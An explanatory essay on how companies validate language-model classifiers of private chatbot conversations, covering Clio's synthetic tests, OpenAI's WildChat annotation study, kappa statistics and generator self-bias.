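# Validating automated conversation classifiers when humans cannot read the data

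## What the classifiers do and why people may not check them by reading

A conversation classifier is a language model given written instructions to label a conversation, or a single message from one, using a fixed list of labels. AI companies run these classifiers on people's private conversations with their assistants, count the labels and publish the totals. These totals have become a main source of information on how people use AI, because surveys, the usual alternative, depend on what respondents remember and choose to report.

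OpenAI publishes its monthly ChatGPT totals in a series called Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work accounted for 32.2% of messages in September 2026, down from 51.6% in July 2024. The series covers adults on individual plans and leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains. A language model labelled all of the million messages behind each month's figure, and no person read any of them, so OpenAI and everyone else need another way to know whether 32.2% is right.

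Outsiders can examine how Signals samples messages. Signals uses the same classifier instructions as an earlier OpenAI study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). But for mid-2025, the study reported that 24% of messages seek information, while Signals reports 18.3%, a gap that Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* points out. The study drew conversations at random and took one message from each. Signals draws messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight, and OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* attributes differences in the reported shares to this change. Labels are harder to examine, because the obvious way to check one is to read the message, which people may not do.

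### Fixed and discovered categories

Chatterji and colleagues used fixed lists of categories. A filter first removes personal details from each message. The classifier then receives the message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing alone. To measure how much use is for work, the classifier judges whether the last message seems likely to be part of someone's work. Its instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of yes and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of no. With other instructions, it sorts messages into 24 kinds of request under seven topics; into asking, doing and expressing; or into 333 work activities adapted from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

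With a fixed list of categories, researchers can compare one month with another, and a second labeller can apply the same written definitions. But the list only covers uses its makers thought of. A new use of ChatGPT is counted under "other" or the closest category, so nobody can tell from the totals that a new use has appeared.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, built to find categories that nobody had listed. The system starts from the conversations and works upwards to a taxonomy, a set of categories arranged in levels. It ran on Claude 3 models, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, but its sequence of steps remains the standard example of the discovery design.

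An invented conversation shows how the steps work and where errors can occur. The owner of a small café asks Claude to write a polite email asking the landlord for two more weeks to pay the rent. The owner spends eight messages adjusting the tone. Near the end, the owner mentions not having slept for days and asks whether it is safe to take a sleeping pill after wine.

Clio begins by extracting facets, which are single attributes of a conversation such as its language, its number of turns or the task requested. A simple program can count turns. For the task, Clio gives a small model the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" and limits the answer to two sentences, without names or other private details. For the café owner, the summary might mention an email asking a landlord for more time but omit the sleeping pill, or mention a question about mixing pills and alcohol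 but omit the email. The later steps sort and name conversations from these summaries and never go back to the text, so they can't recover what was left out. Tamkin and colleagues add that the model may invent details in these summaries, misread slang or miss sarcasm.

Next, another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, *k*, among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Every conversation ends up in exactly one group, however badly it fits. The café owner's summary might lie about halfway between letters from tenants and small-business finance, and slightly different wording could put it in either group. Tamkin and colleagues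 describe conversations as a continuum without clean gaps, so some boundaries are bound to be arbitrary. The choice of *k* matters too, and Anthropic keeps its values secret because coordinated abusers could use them to stay too few to form their own group. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, a later system from Google, call this process lossy because a model writes a rich description, the pipeline reduces it to numbers, and another model has to reconstruct a description from the result.

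Clio also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, to protect the people in it. If the café owner's conversation had landed in such a group, it would not have appeared in the results.

A larger model then names each surviving group. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the group and 50 close neighbours from outside it, and writes a title and short description that should distinguish the group from those neighbours. A title such as "Write letters to landlords about home repairs and rent" could fit most of the group and still be wrong for a summary about a café. In a large group, the model never receives most of the summaries its title is supposed to cover.

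In the last step, the model builds a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, merges near-duplicates, assigns each group to one parent and renames the parent to suit its contents, repeating this level by level until a manageable number of top categories remains. The model works from the titles and descriptions of groups at this stage, so the café owner's conversation goes wherever its group goes. If the model files a business group under housing, it misfiles every conversation in that group. A mistake near the top of the hierarchy can therefore do much more damage than a bad summary, which misplaces one conversation.

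Anthropic's published examples show that the highest-level groups can fit conversations poorly. The examples come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. One user asked why a crew in the online game Roblox would want ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio summarized the conversation accurately, and the lowest-level group, on competitive gaming strategy, fits well. Two levels up, the conversation is under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", although the user wasn't asking for any media to be made. A question in metaphysics and a request for help with graphics-card usage both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which isn't wrong but gives a reader very little information. Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a conversation can be handled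 correctly at every early step and still add to a misleading total.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs to study image requests to Google's assistant Gemini. The researchers let a discovery system suggest a taxonomy, settled on five broad categories, and then had a model answer 21 fixed yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the background.

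### Why researchers do not simply read the conversations

The first reason is privacy. People tell assistants about their health, their families and their employers' business. Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated privacy check on 5,000 raw Claude conversations and found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. Companies have also made privacy promises. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations. OpenAI's researchers used tools that do not display message text, to prevent even accidental reading.

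Tamkin and colleagues give two further reasons. The work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material, and people send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. These reasons matter less for validation, because checking a classifier takes only a sample, often of a few hundred conversations, and a company can limit how much distressing material each reviewer sees. The volume of messages explains why companies need classifiers, but privacy is the main obstacle to checking them by reading conversations.

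Companies differ in how much of the data they let researchers see. In the OpenAI study, the researchers read no messages but could use the label given to each one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched about 1.5 million interactions with Claude for signs of disempowerment, also using classifiers without human review of the raw text. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the analysts worked only with classifier outputs and simple measurements such as sentence length, and reported only on groups of more than 200 users.

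A looser rule lets a few authorised staff read conversations. Anthropic allows a small number of employees to see them for limited purposes, such as enforcing its usage policy or auditing its safety systems. Clio's developers also had raters compare 200 real conversations with their summaries. Anthropic runs a separate safety version of Clio that lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. What its employees may read therefore depends on the purpose of the run as well as the data.

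Google's image study restricted reading the most. Tucker-Ray and colleagues analysed 2.1 million conversations without looking at a single prompt or picture. They worked from totals with random noise added and from titles and summaries of whole groups of conversations. Both were protected by differential privacy, a mathematical privacy guarantee. As Cohen and colleagues note, a system with this guarantee also cannot reveal which conversation went into which category, so an analyst who doubts a total cannot list the items behind it. OpenAI adds noise to the Signals totals too, but does so at publication, after its researchers have worked with the labels.

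### How to score a classifier

Scoring a classifier requires a ground truth, the set of labels treated as correct. For conversations, these labels are partly a convention. Whether a message is part of someone's job depends on the sender's purpose, which the text may not show. A question about photosynthesis, for example, could come from a teacher preparing a lesson or a parent helping with homework. Chatterji and colleagues concede that "we never directly observe the ground truth" and treat a careful human guess as the standard.

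Suppose a person and a model each label the same 100 messages as work-related or not, and the person's labels serve as ground truth.

| | Person: work | Person: not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: work | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Model: not work | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true members of a category that the classifier labels as members, here 30 of 35, or 0.86. Specificity is the share of non-members that it correctly leaves unlabeled, here 55 of 65, or 0.85. Precision is the share of labeled items that are true members, here 30 of 40, or 0.75.

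A published total depends on how the two kinds of mistake balance. The model labels 40% of the messages as work, while the true share, or prevalence, is 35%. If it had missed ten work messages instead of five, the total would have been correct even though the model made more mistakes.

The imbalance can be large. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as OpenAI's, covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of its authors labelled 194 of them by hand without knowing the model's answers. For "expressing", the category for messages that neither ask for information nor request a task, the classifier's sensitivity was 0.78 and its precision only 0.35. Dividing sensitivity by precision shows that it applied the label about 2.2 times as often as the human did, which a reader could not have learned from the sensitivity alone. The study therefore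 treats its figure for expressing as a noisy upper bound.

Simple agreement can mislead in another way. If 95 messages in 100 have nothing to do with work, a model that always answers "not work" agrees with the human 95% of the time and has learned nothing. Kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

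In the table, the person and the model agree on 30 + 55 = 85 messages, so observed agreement is 0.85. The model labels 40% of the messages "work" and the person labels 35%. If they labeled independently at those rates, both would choose "work" for 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 of the messages and "not work" for 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39. Chance agreement is therefore 0.14 + 0.39 = 0.53, and κ is (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.68. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

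For comparison, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports a κ of 0.743 between its classifier and the consensus of two human reviewers. When the classifier and the two reviewers were treated as three separate labellers, a version of kappa for more than two labellers came to 0.605. The study interprets the classifier's score as evidence that the remaining disagreements reflect real ambiguity and not systematic error. Ambiguity probably explains some of them, but κ alone cannot rule out systematic error. In the table above, a model with a κ of 0.68 over-counts work by five percentage points.

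### Four views on validation

Each of these measures needs ground truth, and a rule against reading removes the usual way of getting it. Researchers have responded in four ways. Some test the classifier on synthetic conversations, written by a model so that the topics are known in advance, as Tamkin and colleagues did with almost 20,000 of them. Others prefer real conversations from people who agreed to let researchers read them, such as WildChat, which OpenAI used, or the chats that 73,852 people in the United States shared with Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. A third group thinks nothing can replace the private conversations, so a few authorised staff should read a small sample under strict controls. A fourth approach, taken by Cohen and colleagues, puts a formal privacy guarantee first and measures quality with clustering statistics and LLM judges, which are language models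 that score another system's output.

Four questions divide these views:

- Do error rates measured on stand-in data, whether synthetic or shared by consent, hold for the private conversations?
- Do the classifiers work as well in Georgian or Urdu as they do in English?
- Do they over-count striking topics, so that one question about a sleeping pill outweighs eight messages about rent?
- If the same model shapes both the categories and the test, does a high score show anything more than the model's agreement with itself?

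## The case for testing on invented conversations with known topics

A researcher who asks a language model to write a conversation about index funds knows its topic in advance, so nobody has to read it and guess what the user wanted. The label can also cover facts that a reader could not infer from the text. If the researcher asks for conversations in which a teacher prepares a lesson on photosynthesis, the test can count how often the classifier mistakes the teacher for a parent helping with homework.

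An invented conversation involves no real user, so anyone may read it, including outsiders who want to repeat the test. Large test sets are also easy to generate, and they measure accuracy more precisely. If a classifier is right 94% of the time, a test on 200 conversations measures that figure to within about 3.3 percentage points, and a test on 20,000 to within about 0.3. The model can also write as many examples of a rare or harmful topic as the test needs. If one real conversation in 10,000 is about making illegal drugs, a reader would have to read about a million conversations to find 100 on that topic.

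Synthetic conversations also test a whole pipeline at once, which Tamkin and colleagues give as a reason for using them. Suppose a system summarizes, groups and files conversations, and each step is right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 91% of conversations pass all three steps. If the same conversations tend to fail at every step, the figure is closer to 97%. If small mistakes in one step cause failures in the next, it is below 91%. Testing each step separately cannot show which of these is true.

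### How Anthropic tested Clio

Tamkin and colleagues started their test with broad categories written by people, such as "financial planning and investment" and "theological and philosophical questions". A helpful-only version of Claude, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, divided each category into narrower subjects, such as the performance of the S&P 500 against other stock indexes. Claude then wrote several opening messages on each subject, in lengths, tones and languages that the researchers varied at random. Finally, Claude continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user.

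The researchers made 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 categories, spread evenly over 15 languages. They used the same method to make 19,488 conversations on concerning subjects, in 18 categories that included illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures.

Clio's best-known score comes from supervised reconstruction. Clio summarized the conversations and sorted them into small groups without knowing the categories. The researchers then supplied the 20 categories, and Clio assigned each group to the one that fitted best. A conversation counted as correct if its group was assigned to the category the conversation had been generated from. Clio could assign a whole group to the wrong category, or it could put a conversation in the wrong group. For example, a conversation about software placed in a group about index funds would be assigned to finance with the rest.

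Clio placed 94% of the ordinary conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline, because topics like finance and theology share so little vocabulary that a simple keyword search would probably beat it easily. The categories are also so broad that Clio could divide the financial conversations into badly chosen small groups and still assign every group to finance, so the score is weak evidence about the quality of the small groups. Because Clio assigns whole groups to categories, its errors come in batches, which makes the margin of error wider than if it classified each conversation separately.

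The score fell to 84% on the concerning conversations, with about 3,100 placed in the wrong category. Tamkin and colleagues offer three reasons. Claude tends to be evasive about harmful subjects, which probably hurt its labelling. They believe the same evasiveness also made the conversations themselves worse. Finally, some categories overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, and a conversation could reasonably belong to either.

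Only the first of these reasons is a fault in Clio, and the other two are faults in the test. The score does not distinguish among the three, but people could by reading a few hundred of the misplaced conversations, since no privacy rule protects invented text. The second reason also weakens one of the main arguments for synthetic data, which is that researchers can request as many harmful conversations as they like. A model that is reluctant to write them may supply poor ones.

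Clio used Claude 3 Haiku to write its summaries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name its groups. Anthropic does not appear to have published a repeat of the test with newer models. Newer models may well do better, but the 94% result from 2024 does not establish how well a system that runs on different models would perform.

The researchers also ran Clio on the same conversations without supplying any categories, which is how it runs on real data. They then made a confusion matrix, a table with the original categories along one side and Clio's top-level categories along the other. Each cell gives the share of an original category's conversations that Clio put in one of its own categories. If Clio had rebuilt the original categories exactly, all the conversations from each one would fall in a single cell.

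Clio put most of the software conversations in a category for software development, and most of the health and fitness conversations in one for health advice. It split the book discussions between literary analysis and "analyze complex global issues in politics, culture, and society". It put a large part of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call that placement technically correct but suboptimal. It would be worse for someone reading published totals, because the share for geopolitics would be too low and they couldn't tell from the other category's title that the missing questions were there.

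This run has no accuracy score. The researchers instead inspected the matrices and judged the categories sensible. But this run most resembles Clio's real work, because nobody supplies the right categories for private conversations. The 94% score therefore comes from an easier task than the one behind Clio's published results.

A small test of Kura (2025), an open-source tool modelled on Clio, shows why results on invented conversations are hard to score. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote 190 conversations in three categories: technical development, data analysis and content creation. Kura's lowest-level groups matched these categories with over 95% accuracy. One level up, Kura moved 19 conversations about technical documentation from content creation to software development, which counts as an error on 10% of the data under the original labels. The test's author thought the new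 arrangement made more sense because the documents were technical. The labels record only which request produced each conversation, so they cannot show whether a different grouping is worse.

### What invented conversations leave out

The café owner's invented conversation in the previous section moves from rent to a sleeping pill. Clio's synthetic test is unlikely to have included a conversation like it, because every test conversation starts from one subject in one category. When people checked Clio's summaries of real conversations, long conversations with several topics were the main source of errors, so the synthetic test left out much of the material on which Clio was most likely to fail.

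The test also covers only subjects that its designers thought of. In the run without supplied categories, Clio had to find all 20 itself, which is some evidence that it can discover a use nobody has described to it. But these were familiar subjects with many examples each. A new use of an assistant might be rare at first and might not resemble any category a person would write down.

Invented users also write differently from real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, summarized the task in each, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks with a chatbot. Real users wrote an average of 150 words over about seven turns, while simulated users based on GPT-5.2 wrote 659, or 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. Most of the simulated users made far fewer language errors, and they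 tended to reveal more about their plans and relationships.

These differences probably make simulated conversations easier to classify than real ones. A real user who wants ten more slogans may write only "10 more". A simulated user is more likely to add that the slogans are for a client presentation on Monday, which makes it clear that the message is about work.

Asking the model for shorter, rougher messages does not solve the problem. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated people using a search assistant, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried a blunt instruction to be brief, repeated revisions of the instructions, and examples of real messages. The averages changed, but a separate program could still distinguish simulated sessions from real ones with an AUC of at least 0.85. AUC is the probability that the program ranks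 a random simulated session as more artificial than a random real one, and 0.5 is chance.

Model-written messages resemble a user's writing less than real ones do, even when the model is reconstructing a particular message. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real messages from WildChat with a model's reconstructions of them. An LLM judge scored each message on how much it resembled a user's writing, and the real messages averaged 4.07 while the reconstructions averaged 2.94.

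### Scores on invented and real text

An odd writing style in invented conversations matters only if it changes the classifier's score. The best way to find out is to run the same classifier on invented and real text. The closest experiments come from related tasks.

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, tested models on deciding what a short request is for, a task much like topic labelling. They had six models write synthetic versions of two real datasets, then tested the same six models on the real and synthetic versions. Synthetic and real scores were nearly identical on the dataset with seven kinds of request, but diverged on the other, which has 17 kinds, all about air travel. On that dataset, the mean squared difference in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity, ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 depending on which model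 wrote the data. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of 0.20 to 0.35, which is very large on that scale. Squaring hides the direction of the gap, so these figures do not show whether the synthetic scores were too high or too low.

The ranking of the models was much more consistent. On both datasets, the models that did best on synthetic requests were mostly those that did best on real ones, with rank correlations in F1 between 0.77 and 0.94. Clio's test has 20 categories, which is closer to the harder dataset's 17, but those 17 are all kinds of question about flights and are more alike than Clio's categories. Maheshwari and colleagues also gave their generators real examples to imitate, while Tamkin and colleagues do not describe giving Claude any.

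Where the direction of the difference is known, synthetic text is usually easier for models than real text. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) studied a task close to facet extraction, in which a model read people's past conversations and listed lasting facts about them, such as their occupation or preferred format. The same model processed real conversations from WildChat and three synthetic collections, and people then judged 1,983 of the extracted facts. The share they rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" because of one translation request. In another 16%, the model had confused the content of a task with the user's life, for example by crediting a user with the marketing experience in a fictional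 cover letter.

A classifier that decides whether a message is about the user's own job could easily make that last mistake. But inferring a lasting trait is harder than naming a topic, and the human judges agreed only modestly (κ = 0.314). The study is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it would be for topics.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with more reliable ground truth. The study collected 224 exam answers from high-school students and had a range of models write 224 more in the role of students. The same experts graded both sets, and four models then tried to match the experts' grades. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the expert's grade on 67.6% of the synthetic answers and 37.7% of the real ones. The other three models also did worse on real answers, by 11 to 20 percentage points. A second human grader matched the first on 82%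 of a sample of real answers, so ambiguous grading rules do not explain the gap.

Grading mathematics requires a model to follow an argument line by line, so a 30-point loss is not a good estimate for a topic classifier. But the study helps explain the gap. The mistakes in the models' invented answers fell into a few predictable patterns, while students made many more kinds of mistakes. Changing the text's surface style did not close the gap. If the same is true of conversations, adding typing errors to synthetic messages will make them look more real without making them as varied as real ones.

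Two further studies found similar results. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had models write new versions of two reading tests. The new questions were often valid, but they were easier for models than the human-written originals. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared search systems on 51 human queries and 31 synthetic ones. The systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries, although their ranking was more stable.

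The best result for synthetic data comes from *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026), which grouped a company's real support chats and a synthetic set of 10,000. The real chats had a silhouette score of 0.72 and the synthetic ones 0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean more compact and better separated groups. The similarity is encouraging, but the score doesn't measure whether conversations are in the right groups. The researchers had also modelled the synthetic chats on the real ones, including the share of chats for each service, which would be hard for a company that cannot look at its data.

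These experiments support using tests on invented conversations to compare two classifiers, or two versions of one classifier's instructions. If a new version scores 88% on the same conversations where the old one scored 94%, its developers have good reason to worry. The experiments give much less support for treating 94% as the accuracy on private conversations. That accuracy is probably lower, and none of these studies shows by how much.

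### When related models write and label the conversations

In Clio's test, Claude wrote the conversations and also summarized and filed them. This could raise the score even if the conversations were perfectly realistic. Suppose Claude classifies cryptocurrency advice as finance, while most people would call it technology. It would write such conversations for the finance category and later file them there, and the test would count every one as correct. One step of Clio is partly protected, because the embeddings that determine the small groups come from a model Anthropic did not make.

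Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a way to measure this advantage, which they call the bias factor. It starts from how far a model is ahead of the average model on a given set of test data:

bias factor = (lead on its own data) − (average lead on data written by other models)

For example, a model might score 0.90 on its own data, where the average score is 0.80, and lead by an average of 0.03 on other models' data. Its bias factor would be 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. Subtracting the 0.03 accounts for a strong model's lead on all data, and comparing each score with the average accounts for some models writing easier tests.

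The bias factors were close to zero on the dataset with seven kinds of request, but on the air-travel requests they were 0.113 for GPT-4o and 0.137 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that larger models show little bias, but GPT-4o's result on the air-travel requests does not fit this well. The number and similarity of the categories may matter more than model size.

Later work found similar effects in other tasks. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had models write their own tests of translation into English from Bemba and Aymara, two languages with little training data. Each model was biased towards itself even when it had written only the texts to translate and not the correct answers. One model's texts on different topics also resembled each other more than they resembled other models' texts. Twenty thousand conversations from one model are therefore less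 varied than you would expect from their number.

*Silencer* (2025) had seven models write tests and take them, and it also found self-bias. But some models appeared to do worse on model-written tests than on human-written ones because they had seen the human-written tests in training, so a comparison with public human data can be misleading too.

A common remedy is to have a different company's model write the test data. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on software that ranks job applicants, recommends using one family of models to write the test résumés and another to score them. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), which defends synthetic validation, treats circularity as critical mainly when the same model writes and judges the data.

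Using models from different companies may not be enough, however. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude write answers to survey questions and then convert them to ratings. Claude's rating errors had about a quarter of the variance of those from an embedding-based method. If this came from Claude judging its own writing, GPT-4o's errors on the same answers should have varied more. But the two variances were nearly equal, with Claude's 0.93 times GPT-4o's. Pichardo concludes that the pattern is common to language models in general. The experiment tested ratings rather than topics, but it suggests that models from two companies can share tendencies that a test using both would miss.

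### Building a better test set

Researchers can measure part of the shared-generator effect by having several families of models write conversations for the same categories and reporting a separate score for each family. If Claude labels Claude's conversations much better than those from Gemini or GPT, even after allowing for how hard each set is, the original score may be too high. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend averaging over several large generators because no single one was the most realistic across their tasks, though averaging cannot remove patterns that all the generators share.

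Generating realistic messages probably requires a model trained on real ones. UserLM, one of the simulators that Liu and colleagues tested, was trained on WildChat conversations. It made language errors at about the same rate as real users and was not wordy like the other simulators. But it wrote only 90 words per conversation, and its vocabulary was much less varied than that of real users. Some of the real conversations in the comparison also came from WildChat, which may have biased the results in UserLM's favor.

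People should read a sample of the invented conversations before trusting the scores. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), an LLM judge and human experts rated 50 real and 50 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. The judge gave both sets similar marks, mostly around 9 out of 10. The experts gave the real conversations between 9.67 and 10 on each measure and the synthetic ones between 7.51 and 8.49. Readers can also check whether each conversation fits its label, since a model may drift from its assigned subject.

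The test should also include harder cases. A researcher could ask for conversations like the café owner's, with a main topic and a brief but striking second one, and vary how much space each takes up. Other conversations could leave out the context that reveals the user's purpose, or fit none of the categories. Before labeling the mixed conversations, the researcher would need to write a rule for which topic counts as the main one.

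*LLM as a Meta-Judge* found that synthetic tests ranked scoring methods for question answering much as human judgments did, with correlations above 0.9, but the agreement was weaker for summaries and translations. For a new task or language with no human labels, the paper says people may still need to label a small pilot set of real data to find out whether the synthetic test can be trusted.

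## The case for labelling conversations that users agreed to share

Supporters of consented samples such as WildChat want classifiers tested on text from real people, including those who open with "Hi" and never ask for anything, because simulated users write differently. Researchers can read this text without opening private conversations because the users agreed to share it.

Most of these tests use WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations. Explicit agreement matters because people regard chatbot conversations as private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated these conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts.

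Labelling shared conversations also lets anyone repeat the check. In 2024, two Washington Post reporters sorted 458 WildChat queries into categories and found that 21% were creative writing and role-play and 7% were coding (Willison, 2024). OpenAI has published its classifier's labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so a sceptic can read any of those messages and decide whether the label fits, which no company could offer for private messages.

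Public collections differ in the kind of consent users gave. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from links that users of ChatGPT, Claude and three other assistants had made public. They see this as an advantage because people who know in advance that researchers will read their messages may behave differently. But publishing a link is not agreeing to take part in research, and some users probably didn't expect strangers to collect theirs. According to *chatgpt usage*, a summary of a later Washington Post analysis, public ChatGPT conversations contained more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers.

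### OpenAI's test on WildChat

An appendix to OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* describes the best-documented test of this kind. The researchers picked random user messages from WildChat, each with the usual earlier messages as context, and had OpenAI's own annotators label them using the classifier's categories. Three annotators labelled 149 messages for most tasks, and two labelled 100 messages for work activities. The most common answer among the three served as ground truth, and a senior annotator broke ties.

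The table gives the results as kappas, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns use Fleiss' kappa, a version for any number of labellers.

| Task | Model and plurality | Person and person | All the people | People plus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.83 (0.72–0.92) | 0.66 | 0.66 (0.54–0.76) | 0.68 (0.59–0.77) |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) | 0.60 | 0.60 (0.51–0.68) | 0.63 (0.56–0.70) |
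| Topic (seven groups) | 0.56 (0.46–0.65) | 0.47 | 0.46 (0.38–0.53) | 0.48 (0.41–0.54) |
| Interaction quality | 0.14 (0.01–0.27) | 0.20 | 0.13 (0.04–0.22) | 0.10 (0.04–0.17) |
| Work activity (332 kinds) | none | 0.37 | 0.34 (0.23–0.45) | 0.47 (0.40–0.53) |
| Work activity (41 broader kinds) | none | 0.36 | 0.33 (0.22–0.44) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |

The researchers chose their instructions and models on a separate development set, so they didn't tune the classifier on the messages that produced these scores. However, the development set had only 46 messages. GPT-5 labelled interactions as bad more often than people did on the development set, but less often than people did on the test set.

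Chatterji and colleagues found little systematic bias in either direction when the classifier labelled messages as work-related or not. The topic labels were more biased. The classifier put fewer messages than the annotators did under seeking information, technical help and self-expression, and more under practical guidance, multimedia and "other". Most of the confusion was between seeking information and practical guidance, which differ in whether the answer depends on the user. For example, asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, while asking for a training plan is practical guidance. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that in mid-2025 about 29% of ChatGPT messages were practical guidance and 24% were seeking information. If the classifier has the same bias on private messages, the true gap is smaller, or the order may even be reversed.

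The bias also affects a public disagreement about how much people use generative AI for therapy and companionship. An analysis of online forums had named these as the leading use, while OpenAI's study found that only about 2.4% of messages concerned relationships, personal reflection, games or role-play. All of these belong to self-expression, which the classifier under-labels, so the true share may be higher. But at a rate of 2.4%, a sample of 149 messages would contain only three or four of them, too few to show how much higher. The appendix also reports agreement only for the seven broad topics, so finer figures, such as 4.2% for computer programming, have no kappa.

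The classifier was somewhat more likely than people to choose "doing", but it still labelled more messages "asking" (49%) than "doing" (40%). Correcting this bias would probably widen the gap and strengthen the study's conclusion.

OpenAI could easily have used a larger sample. WildChat contains millions of conversations, and no privacy rule limits how many annotators may read. With ten times as many messages, the confidence interval for work would have been about 0.06 wide instead of 0.20.

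A less obvious weakness is that the annotators also received a one-sentence summary written by a language model, because the context could be long. Chatterji and colleagues describe it as a summary of the earlier messages, but the model was instructed to give the user's intent in the last message, which is very close to what the annotators had to judge. Suppose the café owner's last message is "a bit warmer please", and the summary reads "User is rewriting email to landlord to be more friendly". An annotator who skims the rest may miss the café and answer "not work". If the classifier misses it too, the test counts their shared mistake as agreement.

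The appendix also gives inconsistent figures for work activities. The kappa between the two annotators is 0.37 in the table but 0.27 in the text. For the 41 broader activities, agreement with the model included is 0.47 in the table but 0.40 in the text. Agreement is low in either case. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, has already cited the 0.27 figure in noting that its own annotators agreed better.

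### Why a model can agree with a group better than its members agree with each other

On the first three tasks in the table, the model agrees with the plurality more than the annotators agree with one another. A model exactly as good as one person would produce the same pattern, so this result does not show that the model labels better than a person.

Suppose half of a set of messages are about work, and three people each label 90% of them correctly, making their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

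0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives κ = (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64

The majority label is more reliable than any one person, because it is wrong only when at least two people make a mistake on the same message. It is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A model that is also right 90% of the time agrees with the majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.878 of the messages, for a κ of 0.76. This is higher than the people's κ of 0.64 only because the model is compared with the majority label, which is right more often than one person's label.

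It is fairer to treat the model as one more annotator, as in the last column of OpenAI's table. For work, kappa was 0.66 among the three people and 0.68 with the model added. Fleiss' kappa is roughly an average over pairs of annotators, and adding the model to the three existing pairs creates three more, so the pairs that include the model must average about 0.70. The same calculation gives about 0.66 for asking, doing or expressing, where the people had 0.60, and about 0.50 for topics, where they had 0.46. On these tasks the model was about as good as another colleague and perhaps slightly better. That is still a good result for a classifier, but much more modest than a comparison of 0.83 with 0.66 would suggest.

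The results for work activities look stranger. Adding the model to the two annotators raised kappa from 0.34 to 0.47, so the model must have agreed with each of them at about 0.53, far better than they agreed with each other. Perhaps each annotator overlooked suitable options in the list of 332, while the model received the whole list every time. The model-written summaries may also have biased both annotators towards a model's interpretation. The published scores fit either explanation.

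Majority voting also keeps any mistake that most annotators share. If all three annotators assume that every question about a spreadsheet is for work, the plurality label will be wrong for every household budget, and a classifier that makes the same mistake will score perfectly on them.

### What low agreement between people means

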